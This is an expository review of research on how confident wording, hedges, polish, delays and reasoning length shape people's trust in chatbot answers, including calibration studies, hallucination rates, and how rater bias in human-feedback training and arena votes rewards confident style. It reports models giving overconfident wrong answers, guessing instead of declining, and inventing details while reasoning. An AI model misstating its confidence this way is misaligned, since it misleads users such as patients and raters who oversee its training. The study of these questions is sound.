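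People generally overestimated the models' accuracy and could barely tell right answers from wrong ones. The area under the ROC curve for their judgments, where 0.5 is guessing, was between 0.59 and 0.60 for all three models. The models' internal confidence scored between 0.75 and 0.78, so it contained information about errors that the explanations did not convey.

The overestimate may be partly due to the choice of questions. Steyvers and colleagues deliberately included many questions on which the models had low confidence, and GPT-3.5 got only 55% of its set right. Someone who assumed the chatbot was about as accurate as usual would have overestimated it. The choice of questions is a weaker explanation for why people were poor at telling right answers from wrong ones, because that ability does not depend on how confident they were in the answers on average.

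In a second experiment, 179 people saw a model's answers worded as "not sure," "somewhat sure" or "sure," with a long explanation, a short one or none. People believed the answers more at each step up in confidence, and also when the explanation was longer. The long explanations were typically 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and the short ones 24 to 34.

Longer explanations did not help people tell correct answers from incorrect ones. The data were about four times as likely if length made no difference as if it did. The area under the curve was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none. Both values are close to 0.5, the level expected from guessing, perhaps because the models' statements of confidence in this experiment were unrelated to their internal confidence.

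*Fostering appropriate reliance on large language models*, an experiment with 308 people, found a similar pattern for reliance, with explanations making people rely more on both correct and incorrect answers. Explanations with inconsistencies, however, reduced reliance on incorrect answers. Readers therefore do not go by length alone, but they rely less on an incorrect answer only when they can see a flaw in its explanation.

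Wording has an even larger effect when people have little other information. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) tested different phrases in a simulated trivia task. People relied on an answer 4% of the time after "I'm not sure, maybe it's," 52% after "I'm pretty sure it's" and 96% after "I am certain it's." These figures are rough. All are multiples of 4%, which suggests that each phrase was tested with only about 25 judgments, too few to show that "fairly sure," at 68%, leads to more reliance than "pretty sure."

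### Hedged answers to medical questions

Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But…*, tested hedges in a more realistic setting, where everyone could check answers by following links or searching the internet. They gave 404 people eight yes-or-no medical questions that most people could not answer from memory. Some participants had no AI, and the rest saw answers that Microsoft's Copilot had written in 2023, four right and four wrong. One group saw these answers without hedges. For two other groups, half the answers began with a hedge, which was in the first person for one group ("I'm not sure, but it seems…") and impersonal for the other ("There is uncertainty, but it seems…").

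The table shows the percentage of people's final answers that matched the AI's. For the group without AI, it shows how often they reached the same answer on their own.

| Group | Matched right answers | Matched wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| AI, no hedges | 88.5 | 67.0 |
| AI, first-person hedges | 90.2 | 52.2 |
| AI, impersonal hedges | 88.7 | 59.9 |
| No AI | 77.9 | 35.3 |

First-person hedges reduced over-reliance by about 15 points, with no sign of more under-reliance. They also raised overall accuracy from 63.9% to 72.8%, a statistically significant increase. Accuracy with impersonal hedges was 67.9%, which was not significantly higher than 63.9%. The separate results for right and wrong answers are less certain, because they come from an exploratory analysis with only four questions of each kind.

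The researchers chose which answers to hedge at random, so the hedges did not indicate which answers were wrong. The improvement most likely came from people checking the answers. In the first-person group, people reported doing their own internet search for 34% of hedged answers and 23% of unhedged ones. Hedging some answers may also have made this group more careful in general, since they accepted 56% of the wrong answers that had no hedge, compared with 67% in the group that never saw a hedge.

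Someone who cannot check the answers would not get this benefit, because a randomly placed hedge could only lower their belief in right and wrong answers alike. People who saw first-person hedges were also less willing to use the system again, even though they did not rate it as less trustworthy.

The group without AI did best, at 74.2%. About 93% of them searched for themselves, compared with 19% of those who saw unhedged AI answers. But this AI was wrong half the time. If people kept accepting right and wrong answers at the rates in the table, those who saw unhedged answers would do better than the group without AI once the AI was right about 75% of the time.

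### A confident tone in flawed reasoning

A confident tone might also stop people from looking for mistakes in an explanation. Park, Deng and colleagues (2025; not the Park who studied slow algorithms) tested this in *Critical or Compliant?*, using moral judgments about scenes with a picture and a description. Each of the 800 participants saw one AI judgment with reasoning that was either sound or had one planted flaw: a missing step, a contradiction or an invented detail. The tone was hedged ("might," "perhaps"), neutral or confident ("clearly," "without doubt").

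Participants reported an error in 50.4% of cases when the tone was hedged, 47.0% when it was neutral and 40.5% when it was confident. Tone did not significantly affect how much they agreed with the judgment or trusted the system.

Park, Deng and colleagues conclude that a confident tone makes people less likely to detect errors. But their percentages for each tone seem to include people who saw sound reasoning, for whom reporting an error was a false alarm. Across the three kinds of flaw, people reported an error 58% of the time on average, well above the figure for any tone. Including sound reasoning, where 15.5% reported an error, lowers the average to 48%, close to the figures for tone. A confident tone may therefore have made people less critical of both sound and flawed reasoning, without making them worse at telling the two apart.

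Two differences between the studies may explain why the moral study found no effect on trust, despite Steyvers and colleagues' results. People usually have their own opinion about a moral question, but few of Steyvers and colleagues' participants knew the answers to the exam questions. Each participant in the moral study also saw only one tone, so they couldn't compare confident answers with hesitant ones.

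### Hedging every answer or only the wrong ones

Whether a hedge helps someone who cannot check depends on where it appears. Let *w* be the share of wrong answers with a hedge, *r* the share of right answers with one, and *d* the amount by which a hedge lowers acceptance. If *d* is the same for both, acceptance of wrong answers falls by *w* × *d* and acceptance of right ones by *r* × *d*. The gap between the two acceptance rates then changes as follows:

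increase in gap = (*w* − *r*) × *d*

When hedges are equally common on right and wrong answers, the gap between how often people accept right answers and wrong ones stays the same, and any fall in over-reliance comes with an equal rise in under-reliance. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), language models hedged 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones. If each hedge lowered acceptance by 15 percentage points, acceptance would fall by 3.7 points for wrong answers and 1.7 points for right ones, so the gap would grow by only 2 points.

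To estimate the effect of better-placed hedges, Steyvers and colleagues reanalyzed only the judgments from their second experiment in which the wording happened to match the model's internal confidence, such as "not sure" when confidence was low. Both calibration and discrimination were better in this subset than with the models' usual explanations. But participants' own answers to the exam questions did not become more accurate, because people who doubted the model still had no better answer to give. That matters less outside an experiment, where someone who doubts an answer can ask an expert.

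Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026) compared well-placed and badly placed hedges in *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*. They used recordings in which a person told GPT-4.1 which puzzle pieces to place. The 210 participants took that person's role and decided whether to accept each of the AI's moves, about 36% of which were right. Most participants could not see the board, so they relied on the AI's message.

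| AI's message | Right moves accepted (%) | Wrong moves accepted (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 79.0 | 78.3 |
| With a description of the piece | 78.6 | 57.1 |
| Description, hedges only on wrong moves | 73.7 | 36.4 |
| Description, hedges based on the model's uncertainty | 60.1 | 50.2 |

People accepted right and wrong moves equally often with the original messages. A precise description of the piece helped people tell them apart, because they could compare it with the instruction. Adding hedges to about half of the wrong moves helped further, and people still accepted right moves almost as often. But the researchers could place these hedges only because they knew which moves were wrong.

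A real system would have to use the model's own uncertainty, which predicted errors poorly here. Of the 42 moves flagged as uncertain, 29 (69%) were wrong, barely more than the 64% of all moves that were wrong. With hedges based on this uncertainty, people accepted fewer right moves and only slightly fewer wrong ones than with the description alone, though neither change was statistically significant. They were significantly worse at telling right moves from wrong ones than with the accurately placed hedges.

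(When Poelitz and colleagues discuss the medical experiment, they write that hedges did not improve accuracy. In fact, first-person hedges improved it by about nine points.)

Whether it is worth lowering trust in every answer depends on whether believing a wrong answer does more harm than dismissing a correct one. If the man taking the heart drug believes a mistaken warning about grapefruit juice, he only misses a drink, but dismissing a correct warning could harm him. A chatbot that hedged all its warnings would make him more likely to dismiss a correct one.

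## How far speed, polish and confidence track correctness

Like a hedge, a long wait or clumsy writing can help a reader only if it is more common with wrong answers than with right ones. The worry that these cues mislead people depends on the link with correctness being weak for AI. In full, the argument goes like this:

1. The cue changes how much people believe an answer.
2. When a human answers, the cue is informative. For example, a colleague who sounds sure is more likely to be right than one who sounds doubtful.
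3. When an AI answers, the cue is less informative.
4. Therefore, people who judge AI answers by habits they learned from humans will misplace their trust.

People rely on some cues more than others. Confident wording can change reliance greatly, while delays had only small effects on how people rated algorithms and chatbots in experiments by Efendić and colleagues and by Tan and colleagues. Even among humans, sounding confident is only weakly linked to being right in many studies. Whether a cue tracks correctness in AI answers is the easiest question to test, because researchers only have to compare the cue with an answer key.

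### An old habit with a new source

An invented example shows how trust goes wrong if the whole argument holds. A reader thinks an answer has a 70% chance of being right before he notices how well written it is. Among the people whose answers he is used to reading, 80% of right answers are polished, and so are 40% of wrong ones. By Bayes' rule, which gives the probability of a claim after new evidence, the chance that a polished answer is right is

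(0.7 × 0.8) / (0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.4) = 0.56 / 0.68 ≈ 0.82.

He then starts using a chatbot that is also right 70% of the time, but writes 98% of its right answers and 97% of its wrong ones in polished prose. For the chatbot, the chance is

(0.7 × 0.98) / (0.7 × 0.98 + 0.3 × 0.97) = 0.686 / 0.977 ≈ 0.70.

He should still be 70% sure, but his old habit makes him 82% sure, so he trusts the answer too much by 12 points.

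Polish is twice as common on right human answers as on wrong ones, so it doubles the odds that an answer is right. For the chatbot's answers the ratio is 1.01, so polish hardly changes the odds. Someone who judged by polish alone would separate right answers from wrong ones with an area under the ROC curve of 0.70 for the human answers and 0.505 for the chatbot's, which is barely better than chance.

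If the chatbot were right 95% of the time, the same habit would raise his belief only to about 97%. Polish therefore causes less overtrust on average as chatbots improve, but it still doesn't help anyone find the remaining errors.

### Polished wrong answers

Braun, Loose and colleagues point out in *U-Space* (2026) that language models can present wrong conclusions with fluent explanations and an authoritative tone. This does not show how much more often right answers are polished than wrong ones.

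*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) comes closer to measuring this. It scored language models' answers for correctness and relevance (how directly they address the question). Across individual answers, the correlation between the two scores was only 0.08, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Across models it was −0.46, so models with more relevant answers tended to be less accurate.

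The paper treats this as evidence that fluency does not imply correctness, but it measured relevance, and an answer can be relevant without being fluent. "No answer in 28 days mean yes" is highly relevant to a tenant's question and badly written. The correlation across models is also unreliable, because every model's average relevance was between 0.73 and 0.82, so small differences decided the ranking. The result is a reason to doubt that a good-looking answer is correct, but whether polish tracks correctness still needs a direct test.

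Readers who see a model's full reasoning trace might find signs of error there, such as repetition, even when the final answer reads well. Wang (2026), in *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist*, analyzed the traces of six models on problems about how things relate to one another. The share of five-word phrases that were repeated was 7.4 percentage points higher in traces that led to wrong answers than in traces of similar length that led to right ones. Each model made only five to eight errors, so this is weak evidence.

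### Four causes of a long wait

A long wait for an AI answer can have at least four causes, and they have different implications for whether the answer is right.

| Cause of the longer wait | What it implies about the answer |
|---|---|
| The question is hard for the model, so it writes a longer trace | Less likely to be right than the model's quicker answers |
| The user or the system chose a larger reasoning budget | Often more likely to be right than an answer to the same question on a smaller budget, at least in mathematics |
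| The servers are busy | Nothing |
| The developer added a pause | Nothing |

A user waiting for an answer usually can't tell these causes of delay apart. The first two have opposite implications for correctness, and the other two add noise. A developer could match an added pause to the reply's complexity, but the reader can see that complexity anyway.

Busy servers and added pauses change how long a user waits but not how long the model's reasoning is, so the wait is a worse cue to correctness than the length of the reasoning. Most of the useful evidence is about reasoning length.

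### Longer reasoning before wrong answers

For a given model and setting, a longer trace usually means a less reliable answer. Braun and colleagues gave three models 1,000 questions from each of four tests, which ranged from trivia to olympiad mathematics. On every test, the median trace was 1.33 to 4.79 times as long for wrong answers as for right ones. The lengths overlapped a good deal, so many long traces ended in right answers.

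Ranking the answers by trace length alone, with the shortest rated most believable, gave an average area under the ROC curve of 0.686. Braun and colleagues' own method, which needs access to the model's inner workings to detect signs of uncertainty, reached 0.711. Trace length is thus a moderately valid cue, and not much worse than their method.

Zhai, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Thinking is Enough?*, sorted four models' answers to competition mathematics problems into tenths by length. Each tenth held 45 answers. The table shows the percentage that were right.

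| Model | Shortest tenth | Best tenth | Ninth tenth | Longest tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 80.0 | 93.3 | 62.2 | 44.4 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 84.4 | 91.1 | 51.1 | 24.4 |
| QwQ-32B | 84.4 | 93.3 | 66.7 | 73.3 |
| Qwen3-30B-Thinking | 93.3 | 100.0 | 68.9 | 84.4 |

DeepSeek-R1 got less than half of the longest tenth of its answers right. Qwen3 averaged 87% accuracy over the shorter half of its answers and 75% over the longer half, though its very longest answers did hold up well. Zhai and colleagues call Qwen3's accuracy essentially flat, which understates the drop between the two halves.

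The setup may explain part of the difference between the models. The researchers limited each answer to 8,192 tokens, and DeepSeek-R1 may have got some problems wrong only because it reached that limit. The limit apparently did not apply equally to every model, since the longest tenth of Qwen3's answers averaged 8,898 words, too many to fit in 8,192 tokens. But the limit cannot explain the whole pattern, because Braun and colleagues excluded unfinished answers and still found that wrong answers had longer traces.

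Hard questions probably explain much of the link between long reasoning traces and errors, but not all of it. In *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology*, Marjanović, Patel and colleagues (2025) found that each mathematics problem had its own best range of reasoning lengths for DeepSeek-R1, and that accuracy was substantially lower beyond that range. Differences in difficulty can't explain this drop, because it occurs within the same problem. They also found that the model often returns to approaches it has already considered, which makes the trace longer without adding new ideas.

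Much of a model's reasoning may be unnecessary even when its answer is right. Zhai and colleagues cut correct reasoning traces short and made the model answer immediately. On average, the models could have skipped 61% to 93% of their steps, depending on the model and the test, and still answered correctly. People who value an answer for the work behind it may be crediting steps that didn't affect it.

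### More accurate overall, least reliable when slowest

A thinking mode can raise accuracy on every kind of question even if its answers are least reliable after the longest waits, so that pattern is not a reason to avoid slow reasoning models. The numbers in this table are invented.

| Questions | Right without thinking | Right with thinking | Wait with thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 easy | 45 | 49 | 5 seconds |
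| 30 moderate | 12 | 25 | 20 seconds |
| 20 hard | 3 | 8 | 60 seconds |

Thinking mode raises the number of right answers from 60 to 82 and more than doubles the number of hard questions the model gets right. But an answer that takes 60 seconds has a 40% chance of being right, compared with 98% for one that takes 5 seconds. Users are therefore better off choosing thinking mode, but they have the most reason to check the answers that take longest. Someone who has learned only that "slow is better" will instead be most careful with the fast answers, which are more likely to be right.

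Real models show the overall advantage. In *ShorterBetter*, Yi, Wang and Li (2025) compared two models of similar size on problems from the American mathematics competition AIME. The reasoning model got 36.7% right and wrote an average of 11,382 tokens per problem, while the ordinary model got 16.7% right with 1,172 tokens. But when they trained the reasoning model to be briefer, it got 53.3% right with 5,288 tokens, so the advantage did not depend on writing so much. These percentages are rough because they match 11, 5 and 16 right answers out of only 30.

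Extra reasoning helps less when the question is about a fact. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (Zhao, Hooi and Ng, 2025) tested 14 reasoning models on questions they had to answer without looking anything up. For most models, reasoning for longer did not consistently improve accuracy, and it often led to more hallucinations. On one set of short factual questions, the share of questions GPT-5 mini got wrong rose by more than 15 percentage points as its average reasoning trace grew from 300 to 3,300 tokens. For gpt-oss-20b, the share rose by 25 points.

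The models made most of these extra errors on questions they had previously declined to answer, which accounted for 95% of gpt-oss-20b's new errors on that set. In one trace, the model went from "maybe in 2005" to "I am fairly sure it's 2005", inventing supporting details, and then gave the wrong answer. Longer reasoning can therefore make an answer sound more confident without making it more likely to be right.

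Zhao and colleagues argue that reasoning cannot supply a fact the model never learned. They also note that some reasoning can still be better than none, even if more adds little. A chatbot that searches the web could use the extra time to find the fact, so their results apply best to answers from memory. A longer wait should not reassure the man with the heart drug if the chatbot answers his question about grapefruit juice from memory.

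### Slow people and slow models

The argument that cues mislead people depends on the same cue having been more informative when it came from a human. Wang compared people and models on visual puzzles in which the solver works out a rule for changing a colored grid. Models tended to produce longer reasoning traces on the puzzles that took people longer, but the correlation was modest (0.16 to 0.30, depending on the model).

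People spent about 8% less time on failed attempts than on successful ones, but models' traces were typically more than twice as long when the models failed.

The difference for people is small because two larger tendencies nearly cancel out. People take longer over hard puzzles and fail them more often, which links slowness to failure. But on any one puzzle, successful attempts took about 27% longer than failed ones, apparently in part because some people gave up early. For models, failed attempts at a given puzzle were longer than successful ones. Each model tried each puzzle only once, so this result comes from comparing different models rather than repeated attempts by the same one.

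A test of intuitive reasoning showed the same trend. On the problems about relations, the result depended on how Wang analyzed the data. The models' successful attempts were longer than their failed ones, as people's were, when he analyzed the models separately, but their failed attempts were longer when he analyzed people and models together. Neither result is firm, because each model made so few errors.

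On the visual puzzles, total time was almost useless for telling whether a person had succeeded, but trace length was much more useful for telling whether a model had. The claim that speed is a less informative cue for AI therefore needs correcting. People may still read the cue the wrong way round. Persistence often helps people solve hard puzzles, so it is natural to give a slow answer credit for effort, but long reasoning by a model is more often a sign of trouble.

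### How much stated confidence is worth

To test whether a model's confidence tracks correctness, researchers usually ask it how likely its answer is to be correct. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models from 2025 or earlier this way. On average, the models were 88% confident and right 79% of the time. Like people, they were overconfident on hard tasks and underconfident on easy ones.

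In one task, researchers gave models a person's sex and an age the person had reached, and asked them to guess the person's age at death. The models then estimated the chance that their guess was within a certain number of years of the truth. The researchers calculated the real chance from US life tables. When the guess had to be within one year, the models' average confidence was 34.2%, but the real chance was 9.6%.

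Reasoning models' average confidence was much closer to the real chance on this task. Across all questions, they averaged 53.5% confidence against a real chance of 54.2%, while the other models averaged 66.5% against 52.8%.

ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, asked 15 models 200 multiple-choice questions. Some had answers that no model could be expected to know, such as the color of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. They used the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower is better. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.103, and a human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question scored 0.105.

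Five of the 15 models had Brier scores worse than 0.1875, the expected score for guessing at random among four options and stating 25% each time. The Brier score depends on accuracy as well as calibration, so a poor score doesn't necessarily mean poor calibration. A model that always states 50% and is right half the time is perfectly calibrated, yet it scores 0.25. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's 0.367 is harder to explain by low accuracy alone. Its stated probabilities were nearly all either close to 25% or between 80% and 100%, and they were much too high on several kinds of question.

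The same number can mean different things when it comes from different models. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, Sánchez (2026) gave several models a short quiz on reading charts and collected 102 answers from each.

| Model | Average stated confidence | Right |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 97.9% | 97.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97.8% | 84.3% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 89.3% | 97.1% |

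A reader could take "98% sure" at face value from GPT-5.6 Sol but not from Gemini 3.1 Pro, while Claude Fable 5 was right more often than its stated confidence implied. The type of task also matters. When GPT-5.6 Sol had to find answers in a folder of financial documents, it was right only 79% to 83% of the time, depending on whether the folder also held irrelevant files.

Most models were badly overconfident when they were most confident about filling gaps in mathematical proofs, according to *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026). GPT-5.2 was an exception. At its highest level of confidence, its stated confidence and accuracy differed by less than one percentage point. The difference was 5 points for Claude 4.5 Opus and 12 for Gemini 3.1.

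A model's confidence can be far too high and still help rank its answers by how likely they are to be correct. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra pick unsolved geometry problems that it thought it had at least a 50% chance of solving. For the 87 problems that turned out to be suitable, its average estimate was 61.7%, but it solved only nine (10.3%). It did better on the problems it was more confident about, solving 4 of the 17 it rated at 75% or more and 5 of the other 70. The area under the ROC curve was 0.714, where 0.5 is chance level.

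The model made these forecasts before starting work, which is harder than judging a finished answer. It also chose the problems itself, so it probably picked many whose difficulty it had underestimated. Still, the study clearly separates calibration from discrimination. The percentages implied about 54 solutions, which was too many, but using them only to decide which problems to try first would have saved time.

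All these studies asked the model for a number or a rating, but chatbot users mostly have only the wording. If a model hedges at the rates found in *Wrong with Confidence* (about 25% of wrong answers and 11% of right ones) and is right 70% of the time overall, its hedged answers will be right 51% of the time and its unhedged answers 73%. A hedge is therefore a useful warning, but the absence of one is only slight evidence that an answer is right.

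### Guessing instead of declining

A model that can't answer a question correctly can say so or give a wrong answer. The company Artificial Analysis (2026) measures this with a test called AA-Omniscience. The test's "hallucination rate" is the number of wrong answers a model gave divided by the number of questions it did not answer correctly, including those it declined to answer.

In September 2026, the rate was 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 51% for the newer GPT-6 Astra. The company's *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...* (October 2026) gave rates of 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. In *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...* (November 2026), the rate for GPT-6.2 Astra was 59%, higher than its predecessor's. Only some models ran at maximum reasoning effort, which may have affected the rates, since Zhao and colleagues found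 that more reasoning can lead models to guess more.

A rate of 59% means that a model gives a wrong answer to 59% of the questions it fails to answer correctly, not that 59% of its answers are wrong. Suppose two models each answer 60 of 100 questions correctly. If the first has a rate of 4%, it gets 1.6 of the other 40 wrong and declines the rest, so about 3% of the answers it gives are wrong. If the second has a rate of 59%, it gets 23.6 wrong, or about 28% of the answers it gives. A reader therefore has far more reason to believe an answer from the first model, even though both answer the same number of questions correctly.

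Whether a model answers at all can therefore be a better cue than how the answer sounds. It is a good cue only for models that decline when they should. A low rate also does not show that a model knows much. Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations* listed the small model MiniCPM5-1B with the lowest rate in early September, at 1%. The most accurate model at the time, Claude Fable 5.1, answered 67% of the questions correctly.

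### Whether people can adjust

The argument that these cues mislead people assumes that people keep their old habits. But Unkelbach's participants learned from feedback to treat clear print as a sign of falsehood, so people might also learn what the cues mean in a chatbot's answers. If the reader in the invented example checked 20 polished answers and found six wrong, he would have a good idea of how far to trust the next one, even without checking any clumsy answers.

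How easily people learn whether a chatbot's speed, polish and confidence indicate correctness depends on what they ask. Someone who uses a chatbot to write spreadsheet formulas finds out within seconds whether they work, while someone who asks about drug interactions may never find out whether the answer was right. What people learn also goes out of date. A person who learned in the summer of 2026 that their chatbot almost never admitted ignorance could have been using a very different model by October, perhaps without noticing.

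Some people start out trusting chatbots too little. If a reader thinks an answer has a 50% chance of being right when the chatbot is right 80% of the time, a misleading boost in confidence from polished writing brings their estimate closer to the chatbot's actual accuracy, but doesn't help them spot errors.

Developers can also change the cues. In *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026), training a model to state its confidence more accurately turned most of its remaining errors into low-confidence ones, without making its reasoning less accurate. If the model's answers conveyed that confidence, users who already trust people who sound confident would be right to trust confident answers more often, without learning anything new.

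## Effects on people who rate and supervise AI

Developers can also unintentionally weaken the link between confidence and correctness, because they train chatbots partly on people's ratings. A confident wrong answer usually harms only the user who believes it, but if raters believe one, the chatbot may learn to give similar answers to everyone.

### How ratings change later answers

Developers often train chatbots with reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare or score answers, and developers train a second model, called a reward model, to predict those judgments. They then adjust the chatbot so that its answers get higher scores from the reward model.

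A man taking a heart drug asks a chatbot whether he can drink grapefruit juice, and it drafts two answers. The correct one is hedged ("I'm not certain, but it may be best to avoid it"), while the wrong one is confident ("Yes, grapefruit juice is completely safe with this drug"). Of 100 raters who cannot check the facts, 60 choose the confident answer.

The reward model has to give the two answers scores that predict this result. Developers usually assume that only the difference between the scores matters:

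P(raters choose A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

For a 60% share, the wrong answer has to score higher by ln(60/40), or about 0.41.

Developers then train the chatbot toward higher scores, with a penalty for drifting too far from its original behavior. If *k* is the strength of the penalty, ideal training multiplies the odds of the higher-scoring answer by e^(0.41/*k*). Suppose the chatbot originally gave the right answer 70% of the time and the wrong one 30%. With *k* at 0.2, a modest majority of raters favoring the wrong answer is enough to raise its odds about 7.6-fold, and the chatbot now gives it 76% of the time.

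Rater mistakes distort training when many raters share them, as with mistakes caused by the confidence heuristic. Random mistakes would mostly cancel out. If 100 raters guessed between two answers, about 50 would choose each, the answers would get roughly equal scores, and training would barely change the odds of the model giving either one.

A reward model also scores answers to questions that no rater has seen. If raters tend to prefer assured answers, the model may score an assured tone higher everywhere, whether or not the answer is right. Suppose a chatbot hedges half of its wrong answers and a fifth of its right ones, and an assured tone always adds the same 0.41 to the score. The same training would leave hedges on about 12% of wrong answers and 3% of right ones. By treating confidence as a sign of correctness, the raters would have made confidence a less reliable sign. For a reader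 who judged by hedges alone, the area under the ROC curve would fall from 0.65 to 0.54, close to guessing.

All this applies only when raters cannot tell which answer is right. If they could, they would choose the hedged answer, and training would make the chatbot more accurate.

### Errors that raters miss

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, tested whether an assertive tone hides errors from raters. They gave five language models hidden instructions to answer cautiously or authoritatively, or no instruction about tone. Crowdworkers were told to check facts on Wikipedia or Google and mark the errors in each answer. The researchers checked a sample themselves. The table shows the percentage of answers in which each group found a factual error, excluding refusals.

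| Tone of the answers | Crowdworkers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1 | 12.5 |
| No instruction | 4.3 | 20.3 |
| Assertive | 2.2 | 24.6 |

The researchers found the most errors in the assertive answers, where the crowdworkers found the fewest. The researchers' percentages match 6 errors in 48 answers, 12 in 59 and 14 in 57. These numbers are small, so the real error rates may not differ much by tone. The cautious answers also tended to be shorter, with fewer claims to get wrong. But even if the real error rates were equal, the crowdworkers flagged assertive answers less than a third as often as cautious ones.

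Raters may not have judged the facts separately from an answer's other qualities. As an attention check, Hosking and colleagues sometimes paired an answer with the wrong question. Crowdworkers correctly called these answers irrelevant, but they also marked them as factually wrong more often, although the facts in an answer don't depend on the question. They seem to have formed an overall impression of each answer and let it influence their other ratings. If so, an assertive tone might hide errors by improving that impression. Ratings of overall quality did rise with assertiveness (a correlation of 0.68), although this may also be because good answers sound more assertive.

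In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji had crowdworkers, experts and language models judge answers with deliberate flaws. Answers with factual errors got better ratings than answers that were too short or had grammatical mistakes.

Both studies began in 2023 with models that are now several generations old. Newer models write almost everything well, so raters rarely choose between answers based on obvious faults such as bad grammar. The errors that remain may be harder to notice.

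### Preferring an answer known to be false

Raters can also reward statements they know are false. In *Fool Me, Fool Me* (2024), Bar-Or Nirman, Weizman and Azaria showed people pairs of ChatGPT responses with the same content. One response was plain, and the other had true statements in bold and underlined and false ones in gray and crossed out. People preferred the plain version in 60% of 370 choices.

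Participants saw both versions on the screen, so they could read the markings in one and still choose the other for its looks. Some commented that the plain version was neater. Choosing it therefore does not mean they preferred not to know what was false. A second group had to judge whether a sentence was true after choosing a version, and wait 30 seconds if they got it wrong. In that group, the share choosing the plain version fell to 51%.

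The results of a second pair of experiments are harder to explain by the answers' appearance. Participants chose between a ChatGPT response admitting that it might not know about a recent event and a confident false answer. Although the instructions identified the confident answer as false, participants chose it 70% of the time, and 68% of the time when they had to judge a sentence afterward. Yet they rated accuracy as more important than confidence, and some commented that admitting ignorance made them trust ChatGPT more.

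The participants had no use for the information, so they may have been choosing the response that looked more like an answer. But a reward model is trained only on which response raters chose, so it cannot distinguish a rater who was fooled from one who knew the answer was false and liked it anyway.

### Adjusting rankings for style

Chatbot arenas such as LMArena and compar:IA rank models by public votes, which have a similar weakness. *compar:IA* (2026), a paper by the French site's designers, warns that some visitors may not read both answers carefully and may judge by length, tone or formatting instead.

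In August 2024, Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, described how LMArena tries to separate a model's style from its ability. The site already ranked models with the formula that reward models use, giving each model a strength in place of a score. The adjustment adds a term for style, which for length works like this:

P(A wins) = 1 / (1 + e^−(strength of A − strength of B + *g* × *z*))

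Here *z* is the difference in length between the two answers divided by their combined length, and *g* is the weight that best fits all the votes. Similar terms cover headings, bold text and lists.

Suppose model A beats model B in 60% of votes, and A's answers are 600 tokens long while B's are 200. Then *z* is 400/800, or 0.5. If *g* is also 0.5, length accounts for 0.25 of A's log-odds lead of 0.41. The remaining 0.16 gives A an adjusted win rate of 54%.

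When LMArena applied the adjustment, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most leading models of the time, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose. Of the features it adjusted for, length had the largest effect. The site, now called Arena, later added a similar adjustment for positive tone and emoji.

The adjustment treats length as a distraction, but model A might win because its longer answers are more complete. The formula would then remove a deserved advantage. Li and colleagues acknowledge that length may correlate with real quality, and they hope to run randomized trials to measure the effects of length and formatting.

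Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes a ranking that adjusts for loading time. Answers that took longer to load tended to win more votes, even after Scale AI accounted for the model, length and formatting. The company suggests that users may take a longer wait as a sign of deeper thinking. However, Chen and colleagues found no detectable benefit when busy servers caused the delay. One possible explanation is that a model on Scale AI's site took longer when it reasoned more, which sometimes improved its answers.

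The choice of adjustment can greatly change how reasoning models rank. Adjusting for loading time alone moved Claude Opus 4.1 with extended thinking from second place to seventh. This adjustment is fair if users rated the model higher because its answers took longer to arrive, but not if they did so because the extra thinking improved the answers.

### What 137,000 French votes show about style

*What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026) applied the same kind of adjustment to about 137,000 compar:IA votes that picked a winner. It measured formatting, length, readability, sentence structure and vocabulary variety (the share of distinct words in each 50-word stretch).

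The table shows how an answer's odds of winning changed when it exceeded its rival by one standard deviation on a feature, with the model and the other features held constant. The last column applies that change to an answer that would otherwise have a 50% chance of winning.

| Feature | Change in odds | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary variety | +16.8% | 53.9% |
| Bold text | +11.0% | 52.6% |
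| Length | +8.3% | 52.0% |

These differences are small for a single vote but add up over many votes. The full adjustment moved 36 of the 116 models by at least ten places. Mistral Large fell 33 places, while GPT-5.3 rose 43.

The separate figures for length and formatting are less certain than they look, because long answers tend to have more bold text, headings and lists. Bold text raised the odds by about 20% when the analysis included only formatting, and by 11% when it also included the other factors.

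Zilinskas and colleagues stress that it is impossible to tell from the votes whether style is a bias or part of quality. A model that answers a question about a drug interaction correctly may put the key warning in bold and explain it in precise, varied words, but a model can present a wrong answer the same way. If voters prefer both answers to plainer rivals, the same association between style and votes appears in the data, although only the first preference helps them. Controlling for which model wrote each answer removes differences in average quality, but a model may still use more formatting on questions it handles well.

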